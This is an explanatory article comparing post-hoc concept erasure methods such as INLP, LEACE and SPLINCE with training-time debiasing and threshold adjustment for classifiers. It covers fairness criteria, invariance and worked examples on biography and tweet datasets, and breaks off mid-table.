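# Removing a Concept After Training or Debiasing During Training: How the Two Are Compared and How to Test for Real Invariance

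## What are the two ways to debias a trained classifier?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, for example a biography to a profession or a photograph to a kind of bird. Debiasing a classifier means stopping an attribute that should not matter, such as a person's gender or race, from influencing its answer. Researchers do this in two main ways. Post-hoc removal, also called concept erasure, leaves a trained model's encoder unchanged and edits the numbers the encoder computes before the model uses them to make a prediction. Training-time debiasing retrains the model, or trains it differently from the start, with an objective, a data weighting or extra data meant to reduce the model's use of the attribute.

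### The biographies

Much of the research uses one dataset, introduced in *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). It contains 397,340 short biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and covers 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. A biography opens with a sentence like "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers remove that sentence, and the classifier predicts the occupation from the rest, such as her degree and her years in patient support. The gender labels come from the pronouns and are only male or female, a simplification that De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge.

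Here occupation is the task label and gender is the concept, the attribute the classifier should not use. The classifier has an encoder, which turns the text x into a representation h(x), and a head, which turns the representation into a prediction. The representation is a vector of numbers (768 in the base version of BERT, the Google language model used in many of these experiments). The head is often a single linear layer that computes a score w_k · h(x) for each occupation k, and the classifier predicts the occupation with the highest score.

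A classifier that predicts occupation from biographies can learn to use gender without gender labels, because doing so lowers its error on the training data. In the test data, 14.6% of surgeons are women. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of nurses are women, and that a biography mentioning hospitals and operations is equally likely to belong to a surgeon or a nurse before we consider the pronoun. By Bayes' rule, "she" multiplies the odds of surgeon against nurse by 0.146/0.90, about 0.16, and "he" multiplies them by 0.854/0.10, about 8.5, so a classifier that minimises its average error will give weight to the pronoun.

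The simplest classifier in the study, which records only which words occur in a text, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women therefore made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a profession even more male than it is. To isolate the effect of explicit gender words, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", and changed nothing else. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of the biographies with this classifier, 12.2% with one built on averaged word vectors, and 4.6% with a recurrent neural network.

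Deleting names and pronouns from the biographies narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but did not close them. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, a separate classifier could still predict gender correctly from a scrubbed biography 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, against 50% by chance. Words such as "husband" and "mother" revealed gender, as did many weaker cues that no list of banned words could cover. Because these cues remain in the text, researchers have looked for ways to debias the model instead.

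A probe is a classifier trained to predict the concept from a representation rather than the raw text. Leakage is how well the probe predicts the concept, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the score a probe would get by always guessing the most common answer. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes a copy of the biographies in which 53.7% of the subjects are men, so a probe that always answers "male" scores 53.7%.

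### The tweets

The other dataset that recurs in this literature consists of tweets labelled happy or sad, with a stand-in for the author's race. The stand-in comes from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016), which started from 59.2 million geolocated messages posted by 2.8 million users in the United States in 2013. Blodgett and colleagues matched each message to its census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. They then fitted a statistical model that combines the neighbourhood's racial make-up with the message's wording to estimate how closely a text aligns with African-American English. Later papers label this estimate "race", but Blodgett and colleagues call the neighbourhood data a rough proxy and point out that not all African Americans speak the dialect and not all its speakers are African American.

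Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, turned this material into a benchmark. They kept tweets for which the model's confidence exceeded 80%, used happy and sad emojis as sentiment labels, and deleted the emojis from the text. They also controlled the correlation between sentiment and dialect by choosing which tweets to include. When the training set was balanced, a probe recovered the dialect from the sentiment classifier's representation 64.5% of the time. When one dialect dominated the happy tweets and the other dominated the sad ones, the probe recovered it 73.5% of the time.

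*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) varied the skew between dialect and sentiment in steps. At an even split, the classifier's rate of correct answers within a sentiment class differed by 0.19 between the dialects. The difference rose to 0.45 when 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. Accuracy also rose, from 76% to 84%, because dialect helps to predict sentiment in data skewed this way. Leakage and the difference between dialects both stayed above zero even with balanced data, so balancing alone does not fully debias the classifier.

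Copies of both datasets vary, which alone can cause small differences between papers' results. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses 399,423 biographies because the full original is no longer public, and the tweets circulate under the names DIAL and Moji with different proportions of each dialect.

### What each family needs and what it changes

Ravfogel and colleagues describe the standard method of post-hoc removal. They train the classifier as usual and freeze the encoder. They then use the representations and gender labels to fit an edit g, in their case a projection that removes the directions a linear probe could use to predict gender. Finally, they fit a new head on the edited vectors g(h(x)). On biographies encoded with BERT, this roughly halved the average gender gap, from 0.184 to 0.095, but profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

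Applying the edit requires the representations and a sample with concept labels, but not access to the encoder's weights to change them. In its basic form, the edit also needs no task labels, so one edit can serve many later tasks. (Ravfogel and colleagues did use profession labels in the biography experiment, to remove gender within each profession.) The newest methods still work without task labels. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that erasure without profession labels left profession accuracy at about 74% on frozen BERT representations and gender accuracy at about 56%, close to the floor.

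Training-time debiasing changes the encoder itself. Adversarial training trains a second network to predict the concept from the representation, and trains the encoder to make those predictions fail. Other methods reweight or resample the data, or minimise the loss of the worst-performing group. All of them need a training run, and most need task labels and concept labels for the same examples. The resulting encoder usually serves one task, but it can learn new features to replace the ones it loses. Applying an edit g to a frozen representation h(x) cannot do that, because g(h(x)) contains no more information about x than h(x) does.

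Retraining without such an objective may not reduce bias. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of text-embedding models for job recommendation, compared a fine-tuned model with its original version on the 28 professions. The average bias score fell by 0.012, too little to distinguish from chance.

### Adjusting only the threshold

A third option changes how the classifier's scores are turned into decisions and leaves the encoder and the representation as they are. Many classifiers produce a score and predict the positive class when it exceeds a threshold. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to pick a separate threshold for each group, sometimes with a random element, so that the groups have equal error rates.

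On tabular data, anyone who only wants equal error rates has little reason to use a method other than adjusting a trained model's thresholds. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on census and medical-expenditure tables, many of them with fairness methods that act before or during training. They then took the most accurate underlying score and adjusted its thresholds. At every level of inequality in error rates, the result was at least as accurate as every other model. One of the training-time methods also took about ten times as long to fit as the plain model. Cruz and Hardt did not test text or images, where scores may be further from the best possible.

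Choosing a threshold for each group does not stop the model from using the concept. The representation contains as much information about the concept as before, and the decision now depends explicitly on the person's group, because the system must know the group to choose the threshold.

| | Post-hoc removal | Training-time debiasing | Output thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Representation, usually the head too | Encoder and head | Cut-off on the score |
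| Access | Representations | Weights and training data | Scores |
| Concept labels | For a sample, to fit the edit | For training examples, in most methods | To set the cut-offs, then for every new case |
| Compute | A fit on stored vectors | One or more training runs | Very little |
| Serves many tasks | Yes, if the edit ignores task labels | Rarely | No |

The term "post-processing" can be confusing. In *fairlib*, a software library of debiasing methods, Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) use it for the projection of Ravfogel and colleagues, but Cruz and Hardt reserve it for thresholds.

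### Measuring fairness between groups

Four measures come up throughout this literature, and one small table of invented counts is enough to define them. In this example, a classifier labels each of 200 biographies as describing a surgeon or not.

| Group | People | Predicted "surgeon" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, surgeons | 60 | 48 | 48 (80%) |
| Men, other professions | 40 | 10 | 30 (75%) |
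| Women, surgeons | 20 | 16 | 16 (80%) |
| Women, other professions | 80 | 4 | 76 (95%) |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions. The classifier fails because it predicts "surgeon" for 58 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so surgeons should be equally likely to be identified correctly whatever their gender. The classifier passes, with a rate of 80% for both men and women. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The classifier fails because it labels 25% of men who aren't surgeons as surgeons, but only 5% of women who aren't. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of task label and concept. Here it is 75%, compared with an overall accuracy of 85%.

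The measures can conflict. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, but here it would label 60 men and 20 women as surgeons and so violate demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity partly because it can rule out a perfect classifier.

With 28 professions there are 28 gaps in true positive rate. Papers usually combine them into a root mean square, the square root of the average squared gap. A value of zero means no profession has a gap, and large gaps in a few professions raise the value considerably.

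Worst-group accuracy shows failures that average accuracy hides. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary image model to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men are rare. The model was right 94.8% of the time overall but 41.1% of the time in its worst group. Worst-group accuracy still depends on the mix of examples within each group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that, in tests of bird classifiers, one method's excellent score fell by about 35% when the mix of species within the rare group changed.

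### Models that score alike

All four measures compare predictions with task labels and groups, but they don't measure how the model reached its predictions. Hardt and colleagues proved that this limits what such measures can detect. They constructed one case in which the best score combines the person's group with other evidence, and another in which it uses only a feature, such as income, that differs between groups. Task label, group and score have the same joint distribution in both, so no test that uses only those three quantities can tell the cases apart.

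The same difficulty arises in experiments. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared debiasing methods on the tweets, with training data skewed 80 to 20 and balanced test data. An adversarially trained model reached 75.6% accuracy and a fairness score of 90.4, where the score is 100 minus the condensed gap in percentage points. Gate, a model that takes the dialect label as an input, reached 76.2% and 90.1. The two models are nearly equal on these usual measures, even though Gate has the concept built into it. Their leakage differs, at 78.8% for the adversarial model and 100% for Gate.

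Picking the model with the lowest probe score is unreliable, because the head can ignore a concept that the representation contains, and it may use a concept even when the probe score is low. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) illustrates the second case with two encoders for the profession task. Both allow perfect profession accuracy and hold the gender probe to 50%, which is chance. One encoder passes on only information about profession, while the other mixes in some information about gender, and the predictions depend on it.

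## What would make a classifier truly invariant?

Researchers use the word "invariant" for four different properties, and a classifier can have one of them without the others. In the table below, X is the input, h(X) its representation, A the concept, Y the task label and Ŷ the prediction. Two of these are independent if knowing one doesn't help you guess the other.

| Property | Condition | Usual test |
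|---|---|---|
| Independent representation | h(X) is independent of A | Train a probe for the concept on h(X) |
| Independent predictions (demographic parity) | Ŷ is independent of A | Compare the groups' rates of positive predictions |
| Separation (equalized odds) | Ŷ is independent of A among cases with the same Y | Compare true and false positive rates |
| Counterfactual invariance | Ŷ would stay the same if A alone changed | Change the concept in the input and compare predictions |

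If the representation h(X) is independent of A, the predictions are too, because the head computes them from h(X) alone. The predictions can also be independent of A when h(X) is not, since the head can ignore part of its input. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that, similarly, if h(X) is independent of A among cases with the same Y, the predictions satisfy separation. To test for this conditional independence, a probe has to be run on cases that share a task label, whereas an ordinary probe mixes all the labels.

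Passing one of these tests doesn't fully establish the property it checks. A probe that scores no better than chance rules out only the patterns that this type of probe can learn. Worst-group accuracy is a partial check on separation. If a classifier is at least 95% accurate in all four combinations of label and group, its true and false positive rates can't differ between the groups by more than 5 percentage points. When De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped words in the biographies, they tested counterfactual invariance only for those words.

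### How a concept can be present but unused

Kumar and colleagues describe a representation of two numbers, one for profession and one for gender. Suppose a man's biography is represented as (2, 1) and an otherwise identical biography of a woman as (2, −1). If the head multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 0, both biographies score 2. A probe can recover gender perfectly from the second number, yet gender has no effect on the prediction.

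This holds only if the first number stays the same when gender changes. Kumar and colleagues call a feature "concept-causal" if changing the concept, and therefore the input, would change the feature's value. High probe accuracy doesn't show that a representation has any such features, because a probe can also use features that merely correlate with the concept.

The task label itself is often one of them. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the men and 30% of the women have the positive label. Someone who knows only the label can guess "man" for every positive and "woman" for every negative, and be right 65% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of inference imputation and distinguishes it from conditional leakage, which is whatever the representation reveals beyond the label. A probe that predicts gender with 65%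 accuracy here may have found only the task label, which the classifier is supposed to compute.

Petersen and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, which is far more common in women. Any accurate classifier for it returns more positives for women, so its representation must be statistically related to sex. They also show by simulation that a person's group becomes easier to guess as the number of labels grows, if the groups differ in how common each label is. With 28 occupations, even a perfect classifier's predictions would reveal a good deal about gender.

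### Why independence and separation conflict

Equal rates of positive predictions and equal error rates across groups are two plausible standards of fairness. When the label has two values, a useful classifier can meet both only if the groups have the same base rate, which is the share of a group with the positive label.

Suppose separation holds. Both groups then have the same true positive rate, t, and the same false positive rate, f. In a group with base rate p, the positive predictions come from the positives that the classifier gets right and the negatives that it gets wrong, so the rate of positive predictions is

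t·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (t − f)·p.

For two groups with base rates p₁ and p₂, these rates differ by

(t − f)·(p₁ − p₂).

Demographic parity requires this product to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or t equals f. If t equals f, people with and without the positive label are equally likely to get a positive prediction, so the prediction carries no information about the label.

Suppose the base rates are 60% and 30%, and a classifier has a true positive rate (t) of 80% and a false positive rate (f) of 10% in both groups. It selects 52% of one group and 31% of the other. The gap of 21 points is the difference between t and f (0.7) times the difference in base rates (0.3). If the classifier outputs a score instead of a yes-or-no prediction, the same argument applies to each possible value of the score. He and colleagues prove a version for linear erasers.

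With three or more labels, a classifier can satisfy both conditions, but it loses accuracy. Suppose half the men and half the women are professors, the other men are mostly surgeons, and the other women are mostly nurses. A classifier satisfies both conditions if it labels every professor correctly and picks "surgeon" or "nurse" at random, with equal probability, for everyone else. It can still identify professors, but it can't distinguish surgeons from nurses, which is where the genders differ.

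### The price of equal selection rates

In two groups of 500 people, again with base rates of 60% and 30%, a perfect classifier selects 300 people from Group 1 and 150 from Group 2. To meet demographic parity, it must select the same share of each group, say 45%. In the best case, it knows everyone's true label and makes only the errors that parity requires.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
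| People with the positive label | 300 | 150 |
| People selected | 225 | 225 |
| Positives missed | 75 | 0 |
| Negatives selected | 0 | 75 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 100% |
| Error rate | 15% | 15% |

The two groups have the same error rate but opposite kinds of error. The classifier rejects 75 people in Group 1 whom it should have selected, and selects 75 people in Group 2 whom it should have rejected. A report listing only selection rates and accuracy would show no difference between the groups.

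The two error rates add up to 30 points, which is exactly the gap between the base rates. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that no classifier can do better. If its predictions satisfy demographic parity, then

error rate in Group 1 + error rate in Group 2 ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

The proof uses the fact that a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and its selection rate. For example, if 60% of a group has the positive label and the classifier selects 45%, it must misclassify at least 15% of the group. Demographic parity gives both groups the same selection rate, s, so if their base rates are p₁ and p₂, their error rates add up to at least |p₁ − s| + |s − p₂|. This sum is never less than |p₁ − p₂|, so the higher of the two error rates is at least half the gap between the base rates, which is 15% here.

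Choosing a different s changes each group's error rate but doesn't reduce the sum of the two rates. At 60%, Group 1 has no errors and Group 2 has an error rate of 30%. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the groups, so overall accuracy can stay high even when one group's error rate is high. If Group 1 had 900 people and Group 2 had 100, selecting 60% of each would lower overall accuracy by only 3 percentage points, but all 30 errors would be in Group 2.

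If the selection rates may differ by up to 10 points, the same steps give a minimum sum of 20 points instead of 30. Zhao and Gordon also derive bounds for representations that are only approximately independent of the concept.

The bound applies to every classifier, including those built on an independent representation. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) restates it and turns to criteria that a perfect classifier can meet when base rates differ, such as equal error rates. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) prove that independent representations also lose useful information in cases where base rates are equal. This happens whenever features tied to the concept help predict the label better than the other features can alone, though that association may not hold in new data.

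### How matching representations can mean treating people differently

Making representations independent of the concept within each label avoids the base-rate problem, but Petersen and colleagues object to this too. A label such as "sick" covers many degrees of illness, and one group's patients may be sicker on average. Suppose severity among the sick is spread evenly from 1 to 3 in one group and from 2 to 4 in the other. An encoder that keeps patients in order of severity and gives both groups the same distribution of representations must place a severity-3 patient from the second group where it places a severity-2 patient from the first. Patients with equally severe disease then get different risk scores because of their group.

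Strict matching requires the encoder to use the group or a proxy for it. The resulting representation passes every probe, but the classifier as a whole still depends on the concept. Equal error rates don't require this, because they constrain only the final yes-or-no decisions, not the whole distribution of scores. I find no answer to this objection in the case for strict matching, and Petersen and colleagues allow that milder penalties, which only discourage unnecessary dependence on the group, may still be beneficial.

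### Changing only the concept

Counterfactual invariance concerns individual cases, not groups. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a general definition. Let X(a) be the input as it would have been if the concept had taken the value a. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant if

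f(X(a)) = f(X(a′))

for every pair of values a and a′, except in cases with probability zero. Such a classifier can depend only on the part of the input that the concept does not affect.

Nobody observes both X(a) and X(a′) for the same person. Veitch and colleagues therefore asked what pattern, or "signature", an invariant classifier would leave in ordinary data. The signature depends on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. When a model predicts a film review's star rating from its text, the label causes the features, because the reviewer's opinion of the film shapes the text. When a model predicts how many readers will vote a review helpful, the features cause the label, because readers vote after reading the text.

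The signature also depends on why the label and the concept are correlated. A common cause may influence both (confounding), or a case's chance of entering the dataset may depend on both (selection), as when researchers chose tweets so that dialect and sentiment would correlate.

| Direction | Further conditions | Signature of an invariant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes features | None | f(X) is independent of A given Y (separation) |
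| Features cause label | No selection; confounding allowed | f(X) is independent of A (demographic parity) |
| Features cause label | No confounding; selection allowed; purely spurious association | f(X) is independent of A given Y (separation) |

An association is "purely spurious" if, once you know the concept and the part of the input it doesn't affect, the rest of the input doesn't help predict the label.

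The table is based on how the concept relates to the part of the input it does not affect. If the label causes the features, this part is related to the concept only through the label, so the two are independent among cases with the same label. If the features cause the label and a hidden common cause links label and concept, this part is independent of the concept overall, but comparing only cases with the same label would make them dependent. For example, among reviews with many helpful votes, a badly written review probably got its votes for some other reason, which may be related to the concept. An auditor who required equal error rates in this setting could therefore reject a classifier that is invariant.

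Selection changes the answer because it connects the input to the concept through the label, and holding the label fixed removes that connection. The association has to be purely spurious because otherwise there would be a second connection, through features that the concept affects and that also cause the label.

For the biographies, the causal direction seems clear, since a person's occupation shapes what the biography contains, and that points to separation. But in both of these causal models, the label and the concept are associated only through common causes or selection. If being a woman makes someone less likely to become a surgeon, gender affects the label itself, and the theorem does not cover the case. The choice of signature matters in practice, because training with a penalty for the wrong one could backfire in experiments by Veitch and colleagues.

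### Why a signature is not proof

A classifier must have the right signature to be counterfactually invariant, but *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that a classifier can have it and still fail badly. For example, a classifier might select men who mention a degree and women who don't. If half of each group mention one, it selects 50% of men and 50% of women, so its predictions are independent of gender. Yet changing a person's gender while keeping the rest of the biography the same would flip the decision every time.

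Selection rates alone don't determine how many people's results would change if the concept changed. If the classifier that selects 45% of each group is invariant, changing the concept changes nobody's result. But the 45% it would select under one value of the concept could also be entirely different people from the 45% it would select under the other, in which case only the remaining 10% get the same result both ways. The share of people whose result would stay the same can be anywhere from 10% to 100%, and the observed data are identical in every case.

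Fawkes and Evans prove that, for a classifier with two possible outputs, no set of independence conditions guarantees any minimum share of unchanged predictions. Among discrete causal models that satisfy the conditions, the invariant ones have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from this set would almost never be invariant.

Their last result is that, in almost all discrete causal models, an invariant classifier can use only variables that the concept does not influence. If the concept influences every variable, the only invariant classifier is one that gives everybody the same answer. For an exception, suppose a variable takes the value 0 or 1 for reasons unrelated to the concept, and the concept adds 2 to it. Whether the sum is odd or even doesn't depend on the concept, so a classifier can safely use that. The result excludes such cases as coincidences, but in designed data they may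 not be. It is still discouraging for biographies, because gender may influence someone's education, career and choice of words, as well as the pronouns.

### What it means to change only race or gender

The definition assumes that someone could change the concept without changing anything else except its effects. This is easy to imagine for a chest tube in an X-ray, but philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether it makes sense for race and gender.

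Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, discuss a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, because more women applied to the more competitive departments. The usual causal diagram has a direct arrow from sex to admission and a second path through choice of department. Separating the two effects requires modularity, the assumption that intervening on one arrow leaves the others unchanged.

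Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works like this. In their view, many of its supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status, so there is no "sex-on-its-own" to change while its social meaning stays fixed. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejected the counterfactual model of racial discrimination in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) conclude that counterfactual approaches to fairness may need an incoherent theory of what race is.

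A similar problem arises even for biological sex. Petersen and colleagues ask what a male version of a woman's chest X-ray would look like. It might need a different torso shape, tissue distribution and organ sizes, and perhaps different signs of disease. Changing all of these produces a typical male image, which brings the requirement close to separation again. Changing only some of them requires knowing reliably which features sex affects and how, and they knew of no medical imaging work that had established this.

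Weinberger's *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* offers a way to keep the experiments. Many tests for discrimination change a signal of race, rather than race itself, and observe whether the outcome changes. *Modeling Discrimination* argues that this proposal, like others based on perceived race or on race's separate constituents, does not adequately solve the modularity problem. Even so, a signal test has a definite result, such as whether swapping "he" and "she" changes a classifier's answer.

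The tester still has to decide which signals count as signals of gender, which Weinberger holds is partly a sociological and normative question. In the biographies, "she" is plainly a signal of gender. A degree from a women's college also signals gender, but it is a qualification too, so a classifier that responds to it would pass or fail depending on which of the two the tester treated it as.

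## How does removal from a frozen model work, and what does it guarantee?

Post-hoc removal takes out whatever tracks the gender labels, whether a pronoun or a degree from a women's college, so no one has to decide which words signal gender. Linear methods remove only what a weighted sum of the features can detect, and some have exact guarantees. Nonlinear methods try to remove every kind of pattern but guarantee less.

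### Projecting out the mean difference

Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated features, x₁ and x₂, with averages of zero and variances of 4 and 1. The concept is gender, and half the people are women, coded +1, and half are men, coded −1. The women's average representation is (0.8, 0.3) and the men's is (−0.8, −0.3). The covariance of the two features with the concept is then (0.8, 0.3).

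The simplest eraser finds the line through the two group averages and removes each point's component along it. For a biography at (2, 0), it subtracts 2.19 times the line's direction, (0.8, 0.3), which leaves (0.25, −0.66). Both group averages move to (0, 0).

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) call this Mean Projection. They compared it with 35 rounds of an older method, iterative nullspace projection, for removing gender from word vectors. One mean projection blocked linear probes about as well and changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less, but the older method scored better on a test of stereotyped word associations.

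Researchers use the same operation to steer language models away from unwanted behaviour. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this operation is the smallest edit that removes the covariance with the concept, provided the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance 1. In the example the variances are 4 and 1, so a smaller edit exists.

### Iterative nullspace projection

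Ravfogel and colleagues remove a concept by attacking it repeatedly. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representation, and call its weights w.
2. Delete each vector's component along w, so that this classifier can no longer tell the vectors apart.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeat, until a new classifier can't predict the concept better than chance.

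The finished edit is the product of all the projections. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

INLP often needs many rounds because a classifier's weights may not point along the difference between the group averages. In the example, a least-squares classifier divides each feature's covariance with the concept by that feature's variance, which gives weights of (0.2, 0.3). Deleting that direction still leaves covariances of about (0.42, −0.28) with the concept. A second round deletes the remaining direction, which leaves nothing of the representation. Mean Projection would have kept one of the two dimensions.

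The same thing happens in real models. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) tried to remove 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still beat the majority guess, while their own method removed only 17 dimensions. The choice of method also changed the conclusion about which layer mattered most, since erasure hurt BERT's word predictions most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with the smaller edit. Deleting hundreds of dimensions can also damage a classifier that never used the concept.

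### The minimax version

*Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure* (R-LACE) fixes the number of deleted dimensions in advance and searches for the best ones. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) sets this up as a game between a linear classifier with weights θ and a projection P:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(aₙ, θ · Pxₙ),

where aₙ is the concept label of example n. The classifier lowers its loss on the projected vectors, and the projection raises it.

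The search for P is hard because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set that includes such averages. It alternates runs of gradient steps on θ with runs on P, moving P back into the allowed set each time. At the end it converts P into a true projection. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes INLP as a sequential counterpart of this game, with INLP applying a full projection after each classifier.

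When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies, R-LACE brought the accuracy of predicting gender close to chance with a small edit to the vectors, while INLP did not.

### LEACE and the equal-means theorem

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) needs no search, because Belrose and colleagues proved that these three statements are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. This is linear guardedness.
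- Every group has the same average representation.
- Every feature has zero covariance with the concept.

A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never greater than the average loss of the individual predictions. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training losses for probes, are both convex.

If all groups have the same average representation, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under a convex loss. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average representation. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss on the group is at least its loss at that average. When all groups share one average, the output there is the same for every group, so always guessing that output does at least as well as the predictor. The converse holds for cross-entropy. If a constant guess is optimal, the slope of the loss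 with respect to every weight must be zero at that guess, which happens only when the group averages match.

The link to covariance is one line of algebra. If Aⱼ is 1 for members of group j and 0 for everyone else, then

Cov(Xᵢ, Aⱼ) = P(Aⱼ = 1) · (E[Xᵢ | Aⱼ = 1] − E[Xᵢ]).

An eraser therefore only has to bring the covariance to zero. Among all affine edits that do so (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), LEACE picks the one that moves the vectors least, in average squared distance:

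r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − E[X]).

Here W is the whitening matrix, which rescales and rotates the features so that they are uncorrelated with a variance of 1. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with the concept after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For the biography at (2, 0), the steps are:

1. Whitening divides the features by their standard deviations, 2 and 1. The point becomes (1, 0), and the covariance with the concept becomes (0.4, 0.3), which points in the direction (0.8, 0.6).
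2. The component of (1, 0) along that direction is (0.64, 0.48).
3. Undoing the whitening turns this into (1.28, 0.48).
4. Subtracting it from (2, 0) leaves (0.72, −0.48).

The edit is linear for centred data, so applying it to the old covariance gives the new one. Whitening turns (0.8, 0.3) into (0.4, 0.3), which lies entirely along the deleted direction, so the remaining covariance is (0, 0).

LEACE and Mean Projection both subtract a multiple of (0.8, 0.3) from each point. For this biography, the multiple is 1.6 with LEACE and 2.19 with Mean Projection. Across the dataset, the average squared shift is 2.92 with LEACE and 3.63 with Mean Projection. Guardedness determines which directions must be removed but not where the points end up, which lets LEACE keep them close to their original positions.

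### What equal averages allow

The theorem covers only convex losses, so it doesn't limit accuracy. Suppose a feature equals 1 for 90% of women and −9 for the other 10%, while it equals −1 for 90% of men and 9 for the other 10%. The feature averages zero in both groups. A logistic-regression probe can't reduce its loss by using the feature, but the rule "positive means woman" is right 90% of the time.

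If a classifier selected everyone with a positive value, it would select 90% of the women and 10% of the men. Linear guardedness equalises only the groups' average scores, so it doesn't ensure demographic parity once a threshold turns those scores into decisions. Real representations are rarely this lopsided, but an auditor still has to check the decisions.

Gender may also remain predictable among people in the same profession even when the averages are equal across the whole dataset. Belrose and colleagues point out that when a head outputs probabilities for many professions, a second classifier that takes those probabilities as input may recover the concept.

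### Keeping the task information

LEACE does not use the task label, so removing the concept can also remove some of the evidence about the task. For example, if the covariance of the two features with the task label is (1, 0), LEACE changes it to (0.36, −0.24).

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second condition. Its method, SPLINCE, reduces the vectors' covariance with the concept to zero while leaving their covariance with the task label unchanged. Among the edits that meet both conditions, it uses the one that moves the vectors least. A solution exists only if the task and the concept don't share a direction after whitening.

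With two features, the two conditions fully determine the edit. Each point moves parallel to (0.8, 0.3) until it reaches the line through (0, 0) and (1, 0). The biography at (2, 0) is already on that line, so it doesn't move, although other points move a long way. The last column below shows the score from a frozen head that outputs x₁. Before the edit, this biography's score was 2.

| Eraser | (2, 0) becomes | Average squared shift | Frozen head's score |
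|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Projection | (0.25, −0.66) | 3.63 | 0.25 |
| LEACE | (0.72, −0.48) | 2.92 | 0.72 |
| SPLINCE | (2, 0) | 8.11 | 2.00 |

### Frozen head or retrained head

The three erasers keep the same information, even though their outputs in this table look very different. Each one puts all the points on a single line, and a point's position on the line depends only on 0.3x₁ − 0.8x₂. A new head can compensate for the different lines by rescaling its weights.

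Holstege and colleagues proved that if two projections delete the same directions, new linear heads fitted after each projection without regularization make identical predictions for every input. The proof assumes that the training loss has a single best solution. For a concept with two values, LEACE and Mean Projection delete the same direction, so an experiment with an unregularized, retrained head can't show that LEACE is better.

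The erasers can differ again if the new head is regularized, because a penalty on large weights makes the scale of the features matter. To test this, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to tell professors from other people, erased gender, and fitted a regularized head. They varied how strongly gender and the label were related in training, and tested on data where the two were unrelated. SPLINCE was fairer than the alternatives when the training data were highly imbalanced.

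The erasers also differ if the head stays frozen. For LEACE on the biographies, Belrose and colleagues report results with both kinds of head:

| | Profession accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
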